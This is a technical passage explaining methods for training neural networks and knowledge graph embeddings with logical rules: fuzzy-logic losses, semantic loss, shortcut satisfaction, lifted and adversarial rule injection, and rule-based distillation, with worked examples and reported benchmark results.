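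Gradient ascent can also fail on the Gödel formulas. For "(a or b) and (not a or c)", it can get stuck alternately raising the value of a past 0.5 and lowering it again, and it reached a perfect solution from only 88.8% of random starting points.

The product over all groundings works better once it becomes a sum of logarithms. The slope for a grounding with truth value x is then 1/x, which never vanishes and is largest where the rule fails worst. Rocktäschel and colleagues used this loss, which has the same form as the cross-entropy loss for labelled examples. The average in Logic Tensor Networks also has a useful slope. With p = 2, it equals one minus the root-mean-square error.

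### Sigmoidal implications

To reduce the weight of the many background pairs, van Krieken and colleagues pass the implication through an S-shaped curve. If $I$ is the original truth value, the new one is

$$\frac{(1+e^{s/2})\,\sigma\big(s(I-\tfrac12)\big)-1}{e^{s/2}-1},$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $s$ sets the steepness. The rescaling keeps 0 at 0 and 1 at 1. The curve is steepest where the rule is half true and nearly flat at both ends.

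The Abe–Bart instance has a truth value of 0.905, which lies on the flat part of the curve, so setting s = 9 shrinks the slope for its body from −0.95 to −0.22. The Homer–Bart instance, at 0.44, lies on the steep part, and its slopes for head and body steepen from 0.8 and −0.7 to 1.7 and −1.5. The ratio between head and body stays the same within each instance, but instances with truth values near 0.5 gain weight relative to the others.

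### An experiment with handwritten digits

Van Krieken and colleagues tested the formulas on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. They kept the labels of 1% of the training images and applied rules to the other 99%. The network had to classify each digit and also learn a relation same(x, y), which holds when two images show the same digit. The rules were:

- If x and y are both zeros, then same(x, y), and likewise for the other nine digits.
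- If x is a zero and same(x, y), then y is a zero, and likewise for the others.
- If same(x, y), then same(y, x).

Without rules, the network classified 95.2% of the test images correctly. When all the formulas came from one t-norm and "implies" had the or-form, accuracy was 96.5% with the product t-norm, 95.3% with Gödel and 94.9% with Łukasiewicz. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the product, since its rule loss had ten times the weight of the others. With a less common t-norm, the gradient vanished throughout training and the result was the same as without rules.

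Much of the difference between the t-norms came from how each one defines "for all". Further runs used a different optimiser and replaced these definitions with the sum of logarithms. Łukasiewicz then reached 96.9%, compared with 97.0% for the product and 96.2% for Gödel.

The team also varied the truth function for "implies" alone. The residual form of Gödel has the same head slopes as Łukasiewicz but no body slopes, so comparing them isolates the effect of denial, which pushes bodies down. Accuracy was 96.0% with Łukasiewicz but 90.5% with Gödel, which was well below the network without rules. Under Łukasiewicz, only 7% of the total upward push on heads went to heads that were true. Most of the benefit must therefore have come from pushing bodies down.

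With the product, 92% of the total gradient went to bodies, and 99% of that was in the right direction. But two random images are both zeros only about 1% of the time, so denying every body would be right about as often. The few pushes on heads were far more selective, since they were correct 72% of the time, against roughly 10% by chance. Van Krieken and colleagues nonetheless conclude that researchers should embrace modus tollens, because removing it hurt performance and because most of the useful inferences in these experiments took that form.

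With the Adam optimiser, the sigmoidal and plain versions of the product implication both reached 96.3% accuracy. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the sigmoidal version reached 97.3% and the plain one 96.9%. Adding a second set of rules, about pairs of digits that sum to nine, raised accuracy to 98.0%, the best result in the paper. Ladder networks, which learn from unlabelled images without rules, had already reached 98.9% with only 100 labels.

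### Why the best combination broke ordinary logical laws

The 98.0% result used formulas from different families: the sum of logarithms for "for all", a generalised mean for "exists", the sigmoidal product for "implies", and the Yager formulas for "and" and "or". The Yager "or" is

$$\min\big((A^p + B^p)^{1/p},\,1\big),$$

here with p = 1.5. These formulas suit the different jobs that the connectives do. "For all" combines a great many values, so a formula that vanishes easily is useless there. "And" usually joins two or three, so an occasional zero slope does little harm.

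When all the formulas come from one t-norm, many equivalences of ordinary logic still hold. For example, "B implies H" and "not B, or H" have the same truth value if "implies" has the or-form. This equivalence fails when the sigmoidal implication is mixed with Yager formulas. For Homer and Bart, the sigmoidal implication with s = 9 gives "B implies H" a truth value of 0.37, while the Yager formula gives "not B, or H" 0.40. The slopes differ too, so the outcome of training depends on which of the two forms the rule is written in.

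Mixtures can also fail badly. In the sum-to-nine task, replacing only the mixture's Yager "and" and "or" with the product versions cut accuracy from 97.0% to 20.3%, although using product formulas throughout gave 96.1%. A formula that works well in one combination may therefore work poorly in another, and van Krieken and colleagues offer no general way to predict this.

### Semantic loss: the probability that a formula is true

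Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, avoid the dependence on wording by dropping the separate formulas for "and", "or" and "implies". They treat each output of the network as the probability that a statement is true, and imagine deciding each statement independently with that probability. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the chance that the result satisfies the whole formula:

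$$-\log \sum_{\mathbf{x} \models \alpha}\; \prod_{i:\,x_i = 1} p_i \prod_{i:\,x_i = 0} (1-p_i).$$

The sum runs over every assignment $\mathbf{x}$ of true and false that satisfies the formula $\alpha$, and $p_i$ is the network's i-th output.

Suppose an image must have exactly one of three labels, and the network gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Three assignments satisfy the constraint:

- only the first label is true: 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504
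- only the second: 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.054
- only the third: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.024

The total is 0.582, which gives a loss of 0.54. The loss is 0.81 if the network assigns each label a probability of one third, and 0.20 if it assigns 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The loss falls as the network puts more probability on one label, whichever label that is, so it provides a training signal on unlabelled images.

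Equivalent formulas always have the same semantic loss because the same assignments satisfy them, but their fuzzy truth values can differ. For example, "exactly one of three" can be written as "at least one, and not both of any two", which has a value of 0.61 under the product formulas. Joining the three cases above with "or" gives 0.54 instead. The Łukasiewicz formulas do worse on the first version. If the three outputs sum to 1, "at least one" and every "not both" have a truth value of 1, so the constraint is always satisfied and the network learns nothing from it. Xu and colleagues had this problem when they tried a related fuzzy logic. One encoding always gave 1, and another stayed within 0.01 of it.

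The semantic loss still relies on the independence assumption from the previous section. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that it equals the product loss for any formula in which each ground atom occurs only once. A single instance of the father rule is such a formula, and the probability of satisfying it is 1 − B(1 − H), the same expression as before. The semantic loss therefore has the same slopes for body and head, and the same tendency towards denial.

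### The cost of computing semantic loss

A set of n statements has 2ⁿ possible truth assignments. Applying the grandparent rule to five people involves 25 parentOf atoms and 25 grandparentOf atoms, which gives about a quadrillion assignments to check. Adding up the probabilities of the assignments that satisfy a formula is called weighted model counting, and no efficient method is known for formulas in general.

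Xu and colleagues reduce the work by compiling the formula into a circuit once, before training. The branches of an "or" in this circuit can never be true together, so their probabilities can be added, and the branches of an "and" share no variables, so their probabilities can be multiplied. One pass up the circuit gives the exact probability and one pass down gives its gradient, each in time proportional to the circuit's size. The circuit is small for "exactly one of n", but exact compilation is intractable for some other constraints.

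### What semantic loss improved

The first experiments added the exactly-one constraint to ordinary image classifiers. With 100 labelled MNIST images, accuracy rose from 78.5% to 98.4%, close to the 98.9% of ladder networks. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, it rose from 69.5% to 86.7%, ahead of ladder networks at 81.5%. With all the MNIST labels, accuracy hardly changed (99.34% and 99.36%), because the network already satisfied the constraint on nearly every image.

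The logic itself accounts for only a small part of the MNIST gain, most of which seems to come from pressure to make a confident choice. When Xu and colleagues also trained the network with an older penalty on uncertain predictions, which involves no logical formula, the network reached 96.3% with 100 labels. Semantic loss has the advantage of extending to constraints for which they knew no simple equivalent of that penalty.

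In one test, a network had to mark the edges of a shortest path on a 4-by-4 grid with some edges missing, and the constraint required its output to be a valid path. In a second test, a network had to predict how people rank four kinds of sushi from their ranking of six others, and the constraint required its output to be a valid ranking.

| Test result | Paths, without | Paths, with | Rankings, without | Rankings, with |
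|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single outputs correct | 85.9% | 83.1% | 75.8% | 72.4% |
| Output satisfies the constraint | 7.0% | 69.9% | 2.7% | 55.3% |
| Whole output correct | 5.6% | 28.5% | 1.0% | 13.6% |

All the training examples here had labels, so the constraint helped even with full supervision. It affected validity much more than correctness. A network can output a valid path that is the wrong path, just as it can predict exactly one label and choose the wrong one.

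### Satisfying a rule by never applying it

Denial, where the network satisfies a rule by making its body false, becomes a serious problem when nothing else constrains the body. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) show this in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*. They removed the labels of all the sixes from MNIST and instead gave the network the rule that if an image turned upside down is a nine, then the image is a six. Ideally, the network would use its knowledge of nines to learn to recognise sixes.

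The network could also satisfy the rule by never recognising an upside-down six as a nine, and this happened with all five existing methods in the comparison. On images of sixes, the rule was satisfied 97.0% of the time with semantic loss and 91.3% of the time with DL2, a 2019 method that adds violations for "and" and multiplies them for "or". In all of these cases the rule held only because its body (the "if" part) was false, and its head (the "then" part) was never true with either method. Semantic loss also lowered overall accuracy, from 89.4% without the rule to 85.5%. On USPS, another set of handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 75.4% to 48.7%.

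The slopes of the product formula may explain why. The labelled images include no sixes, so ordinary training drives the probability of "six" towards zero. Suppose the network gives an image a 0.001 probability of being a six, and gives the upside-down version a 0.9 probability of being a nine. The slopes are similar in size, at 0.9 for the head (six) and −0.999 for the body (nine), but a probability so close to zero barely changes when the network's raw outputs change. Measured at the raw outputs, the push to lower the probability of a nine is therefore about 100 times stronger than the push to raise the probability of a six. The upside-down images are not in the labelled data, so no label counteracts the stronger push.

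Li and colleagues change how the loss divides its pressure between the two ways of satisfying the rule. They measure how far "not a nine when turned" and "a six" each are from being true, and call these shortfalls $S_1$ and $S_2$. The cost of the rule is

$$\min_{\tau_1,\tau_2}\; \tau_1 S_1 + \tau_2 S_2, \qquad \tau_1,\tau_2 \ge 0,\quad \tau_1+\tau_2 = 1.$$

Training adjusts the weights $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ gradually along with the network, so they can shift towards whichever option fits the data better. For "and", training adjusts the weights to maximise the sum instead, which puts more weight on the part with the larger shortfall. The method also treats the rule loss as a random quantity and learns its spread, so the strength of that loss does not have to be set by hand.

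With this loss, accuracy reached 98.8%, and the network correctly predicted "six" for 97.7% of the sixes. On USPS it scored 80.2%, close to the 82.1% of a network trained with every label. However, a network that predicts the rule's body to be false for every image still has a loss of zero. The method changes how training proceeds but does not rule out this trivial solution, so the evidence that it works is experimental. The gains were less consistent in recognising handwritten formulas, where the rule was that two operators cannot be adjacent. The method beat DL2 by 65.1% to 62.9% with 2% of the labels, but only by 79.5% to 79.3% with 5%.

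The 2026 paper *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* calls this failure a constraint satisfaction shortcut. According to the paper, it is most harmful in semi-supervised learning, where the rules provide most of the supervision. A later section covers a different failure, in which the network learns to apply a rule but gives its concepts the wrong meanings.

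### Logics designed around their gradients

Later work has tried to design formulas that suit gradient descent from the start. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) contrasts fuzzy logics, whose algebra logicians have studied for decades, with newer ones such as DL2 that come from machine learning. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that no formula for "and" can simultaneously give "A and A" the same value as A, produce the same result however its inputs are bracketed, and have a positive slope for every input.

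Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, give up the first of these properties. Their logic, QLL, uses the whole number line instead of the range from 0 to 1, with lower numbers meaning truer. It replaces "A and B" with

$$\frac{1}{p}\log\big(e^{pA} + e^{pB}\big),$$

a smooth version of the maximum. The slopes for A and B always sum to 1, with the larger share going to whichever is further from true, and neither ever reaches zero.

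The team compared QLL with DL2, four fuzzy logics and STL, a logic first developed for signals that change over time. Their test was stricter than most in earlier work because each constraint had to hold for every image within a small distance of a test image, and a verification program tried to prove that it did. On Fashion-MNIST, the constraint was that the network should never rate footwear above the correct item of clothing, or clothing above the correct item of footwear. The program proved this for 87.2% of the sampled test images when the network was trained with QLL, compared with 31.0% with DL2 and 19.0% without any logic. A standard automated search had found no violations for 99.8% of images with DL2, so such searches, which are the usual test, can greatly overstate how well a network obeys a constraint.

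The advantage was less clear for pictures of dice, where the network had to predict exactly one of each pair of opposite faces. The network with QLL provably satisfied this constraint for 14.7% of images, compared with 6.2% for the network without logic, but both figures varied by several percentage points between runs. All four fuzzy logics scored slightly below the network without logic. In a test of whether the network's label for an MNIST image stayed the same after small changes to the image, QLL scored 46.0% and every fuzzy logic scored 0%.

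Flinkow and colleagues attribute much of this to slopes that never vanish. But the product "and" also has a positive slope for each input, except at the extremes, and it did no better than Gödel or Łukasiewicz. They acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate the effect of the formulas from that of the number range. They also did not test ordinary if-then rules between facts. In QLL, "B implies H" is H − B, so the slope is always 1 for the head H and −1 for the body B. Such a loss always gives some training signal, but it lowers the truth value of the body as strongly as it raises that of the head.

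## Constraining the vector space so that a rule holds for every entity

A loss on sampled groundings tests a rule only on the pairs in the sample. Demeester, Rocktäschel and Riedel (2016), in *Lifted Rule Injection for Relation Embeddings*, avoid sampling by constraining the two relation vectors in a rule so that the head scores at least as high as the body for every possible pair. The method is called "lifted" because it never fills in the rule's variables.

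### Ordering the relation vectors

In matrix factorisation, let $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{h}$ be the vectors of the body and head relations, and $\mathbf{t}$ the vector of an entity pair. The head's lead over the body is

$$\mathbf{h}^\top\mathbf{t}-\mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{t}=\sum_k (h_k-b_k)\,t_k.$$

If $t_k \ge 0$ and $h_k \ge b_k$ for every coordinate $k$, no term in the sum is negative, so $\mathbf{h}^\top\mathbf{t}\ge\mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{t}$.

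Suppose parentOf, the head of the rule, has the vector (0.6, 0.9) and fatherOf, the body, has (0.2, 0.7). A pair with the vector (0.5, 1) scores 1.2 for parentOf and 0.8 for fatherOf. But a pair with the vector (−2, 0.1) scores −1.11 for parentOf and −0.33 for fatherOf, which breaks the rule because the head scores lower than the body. The pair vectors therefore have to be non-negative. The head's vector must also be at least as large as the body's in every coordinate. If it were smaller in one, a pair with 1 in that coordinate and 0 elsewhere would break the rule.

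To keep the pair vectors non-negative, Demeester and colleagues pass each coordinate through a sigmoid, which also keeps it below 1. An exponential would have been enough for the proof, but the sigmoid worked better in practice. They expected this restriction to make the model less accurate, but it did not.

The rule loss is a hinge loss, which is zero once a condition holds by a small margin:

$$\sum_k \max(0,\; b_k-h_k+\delta), \qquad \delta = 0.01.$$

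In the example, the loss is zero because parentOf's coordinates are larger than fatherOf's by 0.4 and 0.2. If parentOf's second coordinate were 0.5 instead of 0.9, the loss would be 0.21, and training would raise that coordinate and lower fatherOf's at the same rate. If the rule used the logistic loss that the model uses for facts, training would keep pushing the two vectors apart even after the rule held. This would be harmful for relations that mean nearly the same thing, because their vectors should stay close.

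This loss also limits the total violation over all pairs. If each pair vector is scaled so that its coordinates sum to 1, the body's score minus the head's score is a weighted average of the differences $b_k-h_k$. Because the hinge function is convex, its value at a weighted average is at most the weighted average of its values. Summing this inequality over all pairs shows that the grounded loss is at most a constant times the lifted loss.

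Unlike the grounded loss, the lifted loss works alongside a ranking loss, needs no independence assumption, and has no entity-pair vectors that the model could adjust instead of the relation vectors. Simple rules also chain automatically. If fatherOf is at most parentOf in every coordinate, and parentOf is at most relativeOf, then fatherOf is at most relativeOf.

The computation a rule adds does not depend on the number of entities. On a single processor core, one pass through the newspaper data took 6.33 seconds without rules, 6.76 seconds with the 36 checked WordNet rules and 6.97 seconds with all 427 candidate rules.

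When a head relation has no training facts, Demeester and colleagues initialise all its coordinates near −8, because the rule loss can only raise them and there are no false facts to lower them.

### Does the model learn the direction of the rule?

To test whether injection does more than make the two relations alike, Demeester and colleagues took the pairs with a recorded body fact and averaged their scores for the head. They then took the pairs with a recorded head fact and averaged their scores for the body. If the model has learned the direction of the rule, the first average should be high and the second lower. All the relations here are text patterns, and both models use non-negative pair vectors:

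| Rule | Head score, no rules | Body score, no rules | Head score, with rules | Body score, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| father → parent | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| party → organization | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| daily → newspaper | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| ambassador → diplomat | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Average of 36 rules | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.28 |

Without rules, the model had learned that the two patterns in each rule are similar but not which implies the other. For "father" and "parent", it scored the wrong direction higher. Injecting the rules corrected this, and left a high score in both directions for "daily" and "newspaper", which the articles use almost interchangeably. This comparison is better evidence than the average truth values from the grounded method because it leaves out the background pairs.

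The scores are not always sensible, though. An average of 0.00 for "father" means that any fathers among the recorded parents also score near zero. For the ambassador rule, the head score fell from 0.93 to 0.31. If the ordering holds, the body cannot outscore the head for any pair, so the recorded ambassador facts must average 0.31 or less. The ranking loss allows this because it depends only on differences between scores.

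Lifted injection handles only implications with a single atom in the body, and only in matrix factorisation. Rocktäschel notes that it is unclear how to lift more complex rules such as transitivity, or how many constraints the relation vectors can satisfy before the space becomes too restricted. A general relation's vector must be at least as large in every coordinate as the vector of each relation that implies it. For example, if fatherOf is (2, 0) and motherOf is (0, 2), parentOf must be at least (2, 2), which gives it a high score for many pairs.

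### Searching for the worst violation

*Adversarial Sets for Regularising Neural Link Predictors* (Minervini, Demeester and colleagues, 2017) extends the idea to longer rules and to models with a vector for each entity. Its method, adversarial set regularisation, searches for the entity vectors that most violate a rule, then changes the model to reduce that violation.

Take the grandparent rule, parentOf(X, Z) ∧ parentOf(Z, Y) → grandparentOf(X, Y). The search, called the adversary, gives X, Z and Y three vectors that need not belong to any real entity. The score of the body is the lower of its two atoms' scores, and the violation is the amount by which the body outscores the head. The full objective is

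$$\min_{\theta,\gamma}\;\max_{S}\;\; L_{\text{facts}}(\theta,\gamma)+\alpha\,\max\big(0,\;\phi_{\text{body}}(\theta,S)-\phi_{\text{head}}(\theta,S)\big),$$

where $\theta$ contains the relation vectors, $\gamma$ the entity vectors and $S$ the adversary's vectors. The function $\phi$ is the model's score, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the rule.

Training alternates between two stages:

1. The adversary starts from randomly chosen entity vectors and changes them by gradient ascent to increase the violation.
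2. The model then changes its own vectors by gradient descent to reduce both the loss on the facts and the violation at the adversary's vectors.

The adversary's vectors must stay in the same space as those of the real entities, which is either the unit cube, where every coordinate lies between 0 and 1, or the unit sphere, where every vector has length 1. Randomly chosen real entities often satisfy a rule already and so provide no training signal, whereas the adversary's vectors are chosen to violate it. Training can reduce the violation only by changing the relation vectors, because the adversary's vectors are not part of the model.

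The method works with function-free Horn rules and any link predictor that has entity vectors. Minervini and colleagues also define scores for "or" and "not", but they tested only Horn rules. The amount of computation does not depend on the number of entities. However, the score for "and" is the lower of the scores it combines, as in the Gödel formulas, so only one body atom receives a gradient at a time.

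### When the worst violation has a formula

For some rules, the largest possible violation has an exact formula, so training can minimise it without a search. Minervini and colleagues derive formulas for DistMult and ComplEx, covering three kinds of rule: a relation is symmetric, one relation implies another, and one relation implies another with the entities swapped. They give none for rules with two body atoms.

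In DistMult on the unit cube, the largest violation of "b implies h" is

$$\sum_k \max(0,\; b_k-h_k).$$

The entities that most violate the rule have 1 in every coordinate where the body exceeds the head and 0 elsewhere. Apart from the margin, the loss on these entities is the lifted loss, so lifted injection is a special case of the method.

On the unit sphere, the largest violation is $\max_k |b_k-h_k|$, which is the same whichever relation is larger. For the parentOf and fatherOf vectors above, it equals 0.4 even though parentOf is larger in both coordinates. Two entities with the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) reach this maximum, scoring −0.2 for fatherOf and −0.6 for parentOf. The loss is zero only when the two relations are identical, so this model cannot represent a one-way rule on the sphere.

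For ComplEx on the cube, write $\delta^R_k$ and $\delta^I_k$ for the differences between body and head in the real and imaginary parts. The largest violation is

$$\sum_k \max(0,\delta^R_k)+\max(\delta^R_k,|\delta^I_k|).$$

It is zero only if the head's real part is at least as large as the body's in every coordinate and their imaginary parts are equal.

If one of these formulas gives exactly zero, the rule holds for every vector in the permitted space, including those of entities added later. The gradient ascent search can't prove this, because it may miss the worst violation. Even with an exact formula, training balances the rule against the facts, so the violation may stay above zero.

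### What adversarial training achieved

Minervini and colleagues first tested the method on small artificial knowledge bases with 30 entities, 15 relations and 135 training facts. Each had ten rules of one kind, and the training facts contained no evidence for them. The test set paired each fact that followed from the rules with a false one, so a random ordering would score about 50. The table gives the AUC-PR multiplied by 100, with entities in the unit cube:

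| Kind of rule | DistMult, no rules | DistMult, with rules | ComplEx, no rules | ComplEx, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r(X,Y) → r(Y,X) | 96.0 | 95.9 | 45.0 | 90.6 |
| r(X,Y) → s(X,Y) | 59.2 | 86.3 | 60.8 | 85.8 |
| r(X,Y) → s(Y,X) | 59.6 | 76.6 | 54.7 | 87.5 |
| r(X,Y) ∧ r(Y,Z) → r(X,Z) | 45.0 | 65.9 | 40.9 | 54.8 |
| r(X,Y) ∧ s(Y,Z) → t(X,Z) | 41.9 | 44.9 | 39.1 | 40.3 |

The method works for rules with one body atom. DistMult gains nothing from symmetry rules because it already treats every relation as symmetric. Rules that combine three different relations are much harder, and both models still score below a random ordering on them. The method can therefore be given such rules, but the model may not learn to follow them. For rules with exact formulas, using the formula cut training time to about a fifth and gave similar accuracy on the cube.

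The second test used FB122, a sample of Freebase with 9,738 entities and 122 relations, and the rules that Shu Guo and colleagues had released with KALE. Minervini and colleagues separated the test facts that follow from the rules by deduction from those that do not. The table gives the MRR:

| Test facts | DistMult, no rules | DistMult, with rules | ComplEx, no rules | ComplEx, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
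| Follow from the rules | 0.874 | 0.948 | 0.887 | 0.984 |
| Do not follow | 0.313 | 0.330 | 0.329 | 0.338 |
| All | 0.628 | 0.675 | 0.641 | 0.698 |

Most of the improvement was on facts that a rule engine could have derived. For both models, MRR on the other facts rose slightly but HITS@10 fell slightly. KALE's gain on those facts was larger, from 0.296 for plain TransE to 0.325, although its final score was no better.

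On WN18, a sample of WordNet, the rules made no significant difference, perhaps because the models had already learned the same patterns from the training facts. When ComplEx had only 20% of the training facts for the relations in the rules' heads, adding the rules raised its MRR from 0.356 to 0.366.

### Equivalent and inverse relations

Two relations are equivalent if each implies the other, and inverse if each implies the other with the entities swapped, like partOf and hasPart. Minervini, Costabello and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Equivalence and Inversion Axioms*, show that a single equation between two relation vectors is enough to make either property hold for every pair of entities. Equivalent relations need identical vectors. For inverse relations p and q, the equation depends on the model:

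- In TransE, $\mathbf{r}_p=-\mathbf{r}_q$. The distance $\lVert\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{r}_p-\mathbf{b}\rVert$ then equals $\lVert\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{r}_q-\mathbf{a}\rVert$, because reversing a vector does not change its length.
- In DistMult, $\mathbf{r}_p=\mathbf{r}_q$, because the model ignores the order of the entities.
- In ComplEx, $\mathbf{r}_p=\bar{\mathbf{r}}_q$, so the real parts are equal and the imaginary parts have opposite signs.

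Unlike the ordering in lifted injection, these equations need no restriction on the entity vectors, but they can have side effects. A symmetric relation is its own inverse, so its vector in TransE must equal its own negative and is therefore zero. One of the test datasets, taken from the knowledge base YAGO3, has symmetry rules for both isMarriedTo and hasNeighbor. If TransE satisfied both rules exactly, it would give every pair of entities the same score for being married as for being neighbours.

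Minervini and colleagues add the squared distance between the two sides of each equation to the loss, with an adjustable weight, so that relations with similar but not identical meanings, such as marriedWith and partnerOf, can keep slightly different vectors. This penalty encourages the property but, unlike exact equality, does not guarantee it.

TransE gained the most from this penalty. Its MRR on WordNet rose from 0.452 to 0.566, while DistMult's rose from 0.840 to 0.851 and ComplEx's from 0.939 to 0.940. ComplEx had already learned nearly opposite imaginary parts for inverse relations without being given the rules. The penalty barely increased the average training time on WordNet, from 31.7 to 32.0 seconds.

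### Rules that hold most of the time

Many useful implications have exceptions. People born in a country usually have its nationality, but not always. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Knowledge Graph Embedding Using Simple Constraints*, give each implication a confidence weight and apply it to ComplEx. They keep the real and imaginary parts of every entity vector between 0 and 1. Under this restriction, a strict rule holds for all entities if

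$$\mathrm{Re}(\mathbf{b})\le\mathrm{Re}(\mathbf{h}),\qquad \mathrm{Im}(\mathbf{b})=\mathrm{Im}(\mathbf{h}).$$

The proof resembles the one for lifted injection. In ComplEx's score, the relation's real part is multiplied by sums of products of entity coordinates, which cannot be negative here, so a larger real part cannot lower the score. The imaginary part is multiplied by a difference of such products, which can have either sign, but if the two relations in the rule have equal imaginary parts, these terms cancel when their scores are compared.

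For a rule with confidence $\lambda$, the loss is

$$\lambda\sum_k \max\big(0,\mathrm{Re}(b_k)-\mathrm{Re}(h_k)\big)+\lambda\sum_k\big(\mathrm{Im}(b_k)-\mathrm{Im}(h_k)\big)^2.$$

The loss therefore penalises the same violation more heavily when the rule is more reliable. It still contains no entity vectors, so it cannot represent which people are exceptions to the rule. It only allows the relation vectors to depart from the strict ordering.

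A program called AMIE+ mined the implications and their confidences from the training facts, so this is a test of injection rather than of outside knowledge. Ding and colleagues also measured the effect of non-negative entity vectors alone:

| MRR | ComplEx | Non-negative entities | Non-negative entities and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| WN18 (17 rules) | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.943 |
| FB15K (535 rules) | 0.692 | 0.727 | 0.803 |
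| DB100K (56 rules) | 0.242 | 0.298 | 0.306 |

The rules accounted for most of the gain on FB15K, the Freebase sample with 14,951 entities, but on DB100K, a sample of DBpedia (a knowledge base built from Wikipedia), most of the gain came from the restriction on entities. The rules' overall weight on DB100K was 0.00001, the smallest positive value in the search, and HITS@10 fell from 44.0% to 41.8% with both changes. Without the results for the entity restriction alone, readers would credit the rules with improvements they did not cause.

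Ma and colleagues extend these constraints to rules with two body atoms. They push the head's real part to be at least the coordinate-by-coordinate product of the body relations' real parts, and the head's imaginary part to be close to the product of their imaginary parts. On its own, this does not ensure that the head scores as high as the body. For example, if the embeddings have one real coordinate, with both body relations at 0.5, the head at 0.25 and all three entities at 1, the constraint holds, but each body atom scores 0.5 and the head only 0.25.

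### Building the order into the model

All the methods so far add a penalty to the loss, so training may leave a rule partly violated. *Improved Knowledge Graph Embedding using Background Taxonomic Information* (Fatemi, Ravanbakhsh and Poole, 2019) makes violation impossible for taxonomies, which are hierarchies of more specific and more general relations or classes. Its model, SimplE⁺, modifies the earlier SimplE, which gives each relation one vector for itself and one for its inverse, and each entity one vector for each of the two positions in a fact. SimplE scores a fact by averaging two three-way products like DistMult's.

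SimplE⁺ sets negative entity coordinates to zero and defines the more specific relation as

$$\mathbf{b}=\mathbf{h}-\boldsymbol{\delta},\qquad \boldsymbol{\delta}\ge 0.$$

The model learns $\mathbf{h}$ and $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, so the head is at least as large as the body in every coordinate throughout training. This guarantees the rule for every non-negative entity vector. Fatemi and colleagues prove that, even with this restriction on entities, the model can still represent any combination of true and false facts if the vectors are long enough. They also show that ordinary SimplE and ComplEx cannot enforce a one-way implication, because reversing the sign of an entity vector reverses the order of the scores.

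Fatemi and colleagues object that the method of Ding and colleagues guarantees rules only for known entities. That seems too harsh, since Ding's proof covers any entity vector in the permitted range. Their stronger objection concerns symmetric relations. In ComplEx, a relation is symmetric if its imaginary part is zero. Ding's method requires equal imaginary parts when one relation implies another. "Married to" is symmetric and implies "knows", so the method would make "knows" symmetric too, although many people know of a celebrity who does not know them. SimplE⁺ avoids this problem because its constraint is only an inequality.

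Fatemi and colleagues ran their main tests on two small datasets, Sport (1,312 training facts) and Location (384), after removing every training fact that a rule could derive from the others. On Sport, HITS@1 was 18.4% for SimplE, 28.8% for the rules alone and 34.9% for SimplE⁺. On Location, the figures were 13.0%, 27.0% and 43.0%. SimplE⁺ therefore did more than reproduce the rules' deductions. However, the Location test set has only 100 facts, and removing the derivable facts put SimplE at a disadvantage. Without any rules, the non-negative version scored about the same as SimplE on larger datasets, with an MRR of 0.725 against 0.727 on FB15K.

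Ensuring that an implied fact always scores at least as high as the fact that implies it does not guarantee a good ranking. Suppose fatherOf(Homer, Bart) scores 2 and fatherOf(Homer, Moe) scores −1, while parentOf(Homer, Bart) scores 2.1 and parentOf(Homer, Moe) scores 3. The father rule holds for both pairs, but Moe ranks above Bart as Homer's child. If a system accepts every fact that scores above a single threshold, the accepted facts will obey the rule. But a system that uses a different threshold for each relation, or takes the top ten answers to each question, can accept fatherOf(Homer, Bart) and reject parentOf(Homer, Bart).

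## Using rules as a teacher that supplies soft labels

The methods so far turn a rule into a loss on truth values or a constraint on vectors. *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2016) instead uses the rule to correct the network's predictions, then trains the network to imitate the corrected predictions. The paper calls the network the student and its corrected version the teacher. Training one model to imitate another is called distillation.

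Their main example is sentiment classification, which means deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. The rule applies to sentences of the form "A but B", such as "The acting is fine, but the plot is dull". Clause B usually determines the overall sentiment, so the rule assigns the sentiment of B to the whole sentence.

### How the teacher corrects a prediction

Let $p(y|x)$ be the probability that the network gives to label $y$ for input $x$. For each rule $l$, a truth value $r_l(x,y)$ between 0 and 1 measures how well that label satisfies the rule. The teacher's distribution $q$ should satisfy the rules better than $p$ does while staying close to $p$, so it minimises

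$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+C\sum_l \lambda_l\big(1-\mathbb{E}_q[r_l(x,y)]\big).$$

The KL divergence measures how far $q$ is from $p$, and is zero only if they are equal. $\mathbb{E}_q[r_l(x,y)]$ is the average truth value of rule $l$ over labels drawn from $q$. The confidence $\lambda_l$ sets the weight of one rule, and $C$ sets the strength of all the rules together. The problem has an exact solution:

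$$q(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p(y|x)\,\exp\Big(-C\sum_l\lambda_l\big(1-r_l(x,y)\big)\Big),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The teacher therefore starts from the network's own probabilities and reduces those of labels that violate the rules.

Suppose the network gives the example sentence a 0.6 probability of being positive, but gives "the plot is dull" on its own only 0.2. Writing $b$ for the clause's probability, Hu and colleagues set the rule's truth value to $(1+b)/2$ for the positive label and $(2-b)/2$ for the negative one. Here these values are 0.6 and 0.9. With their settings of $C=6$ and $\lambda=1$, the two labels get these weights:

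- positive: 0.6 × e^(−2.4) = 0.054
- negative: 0.4 × e^(−0.6) = 0.220

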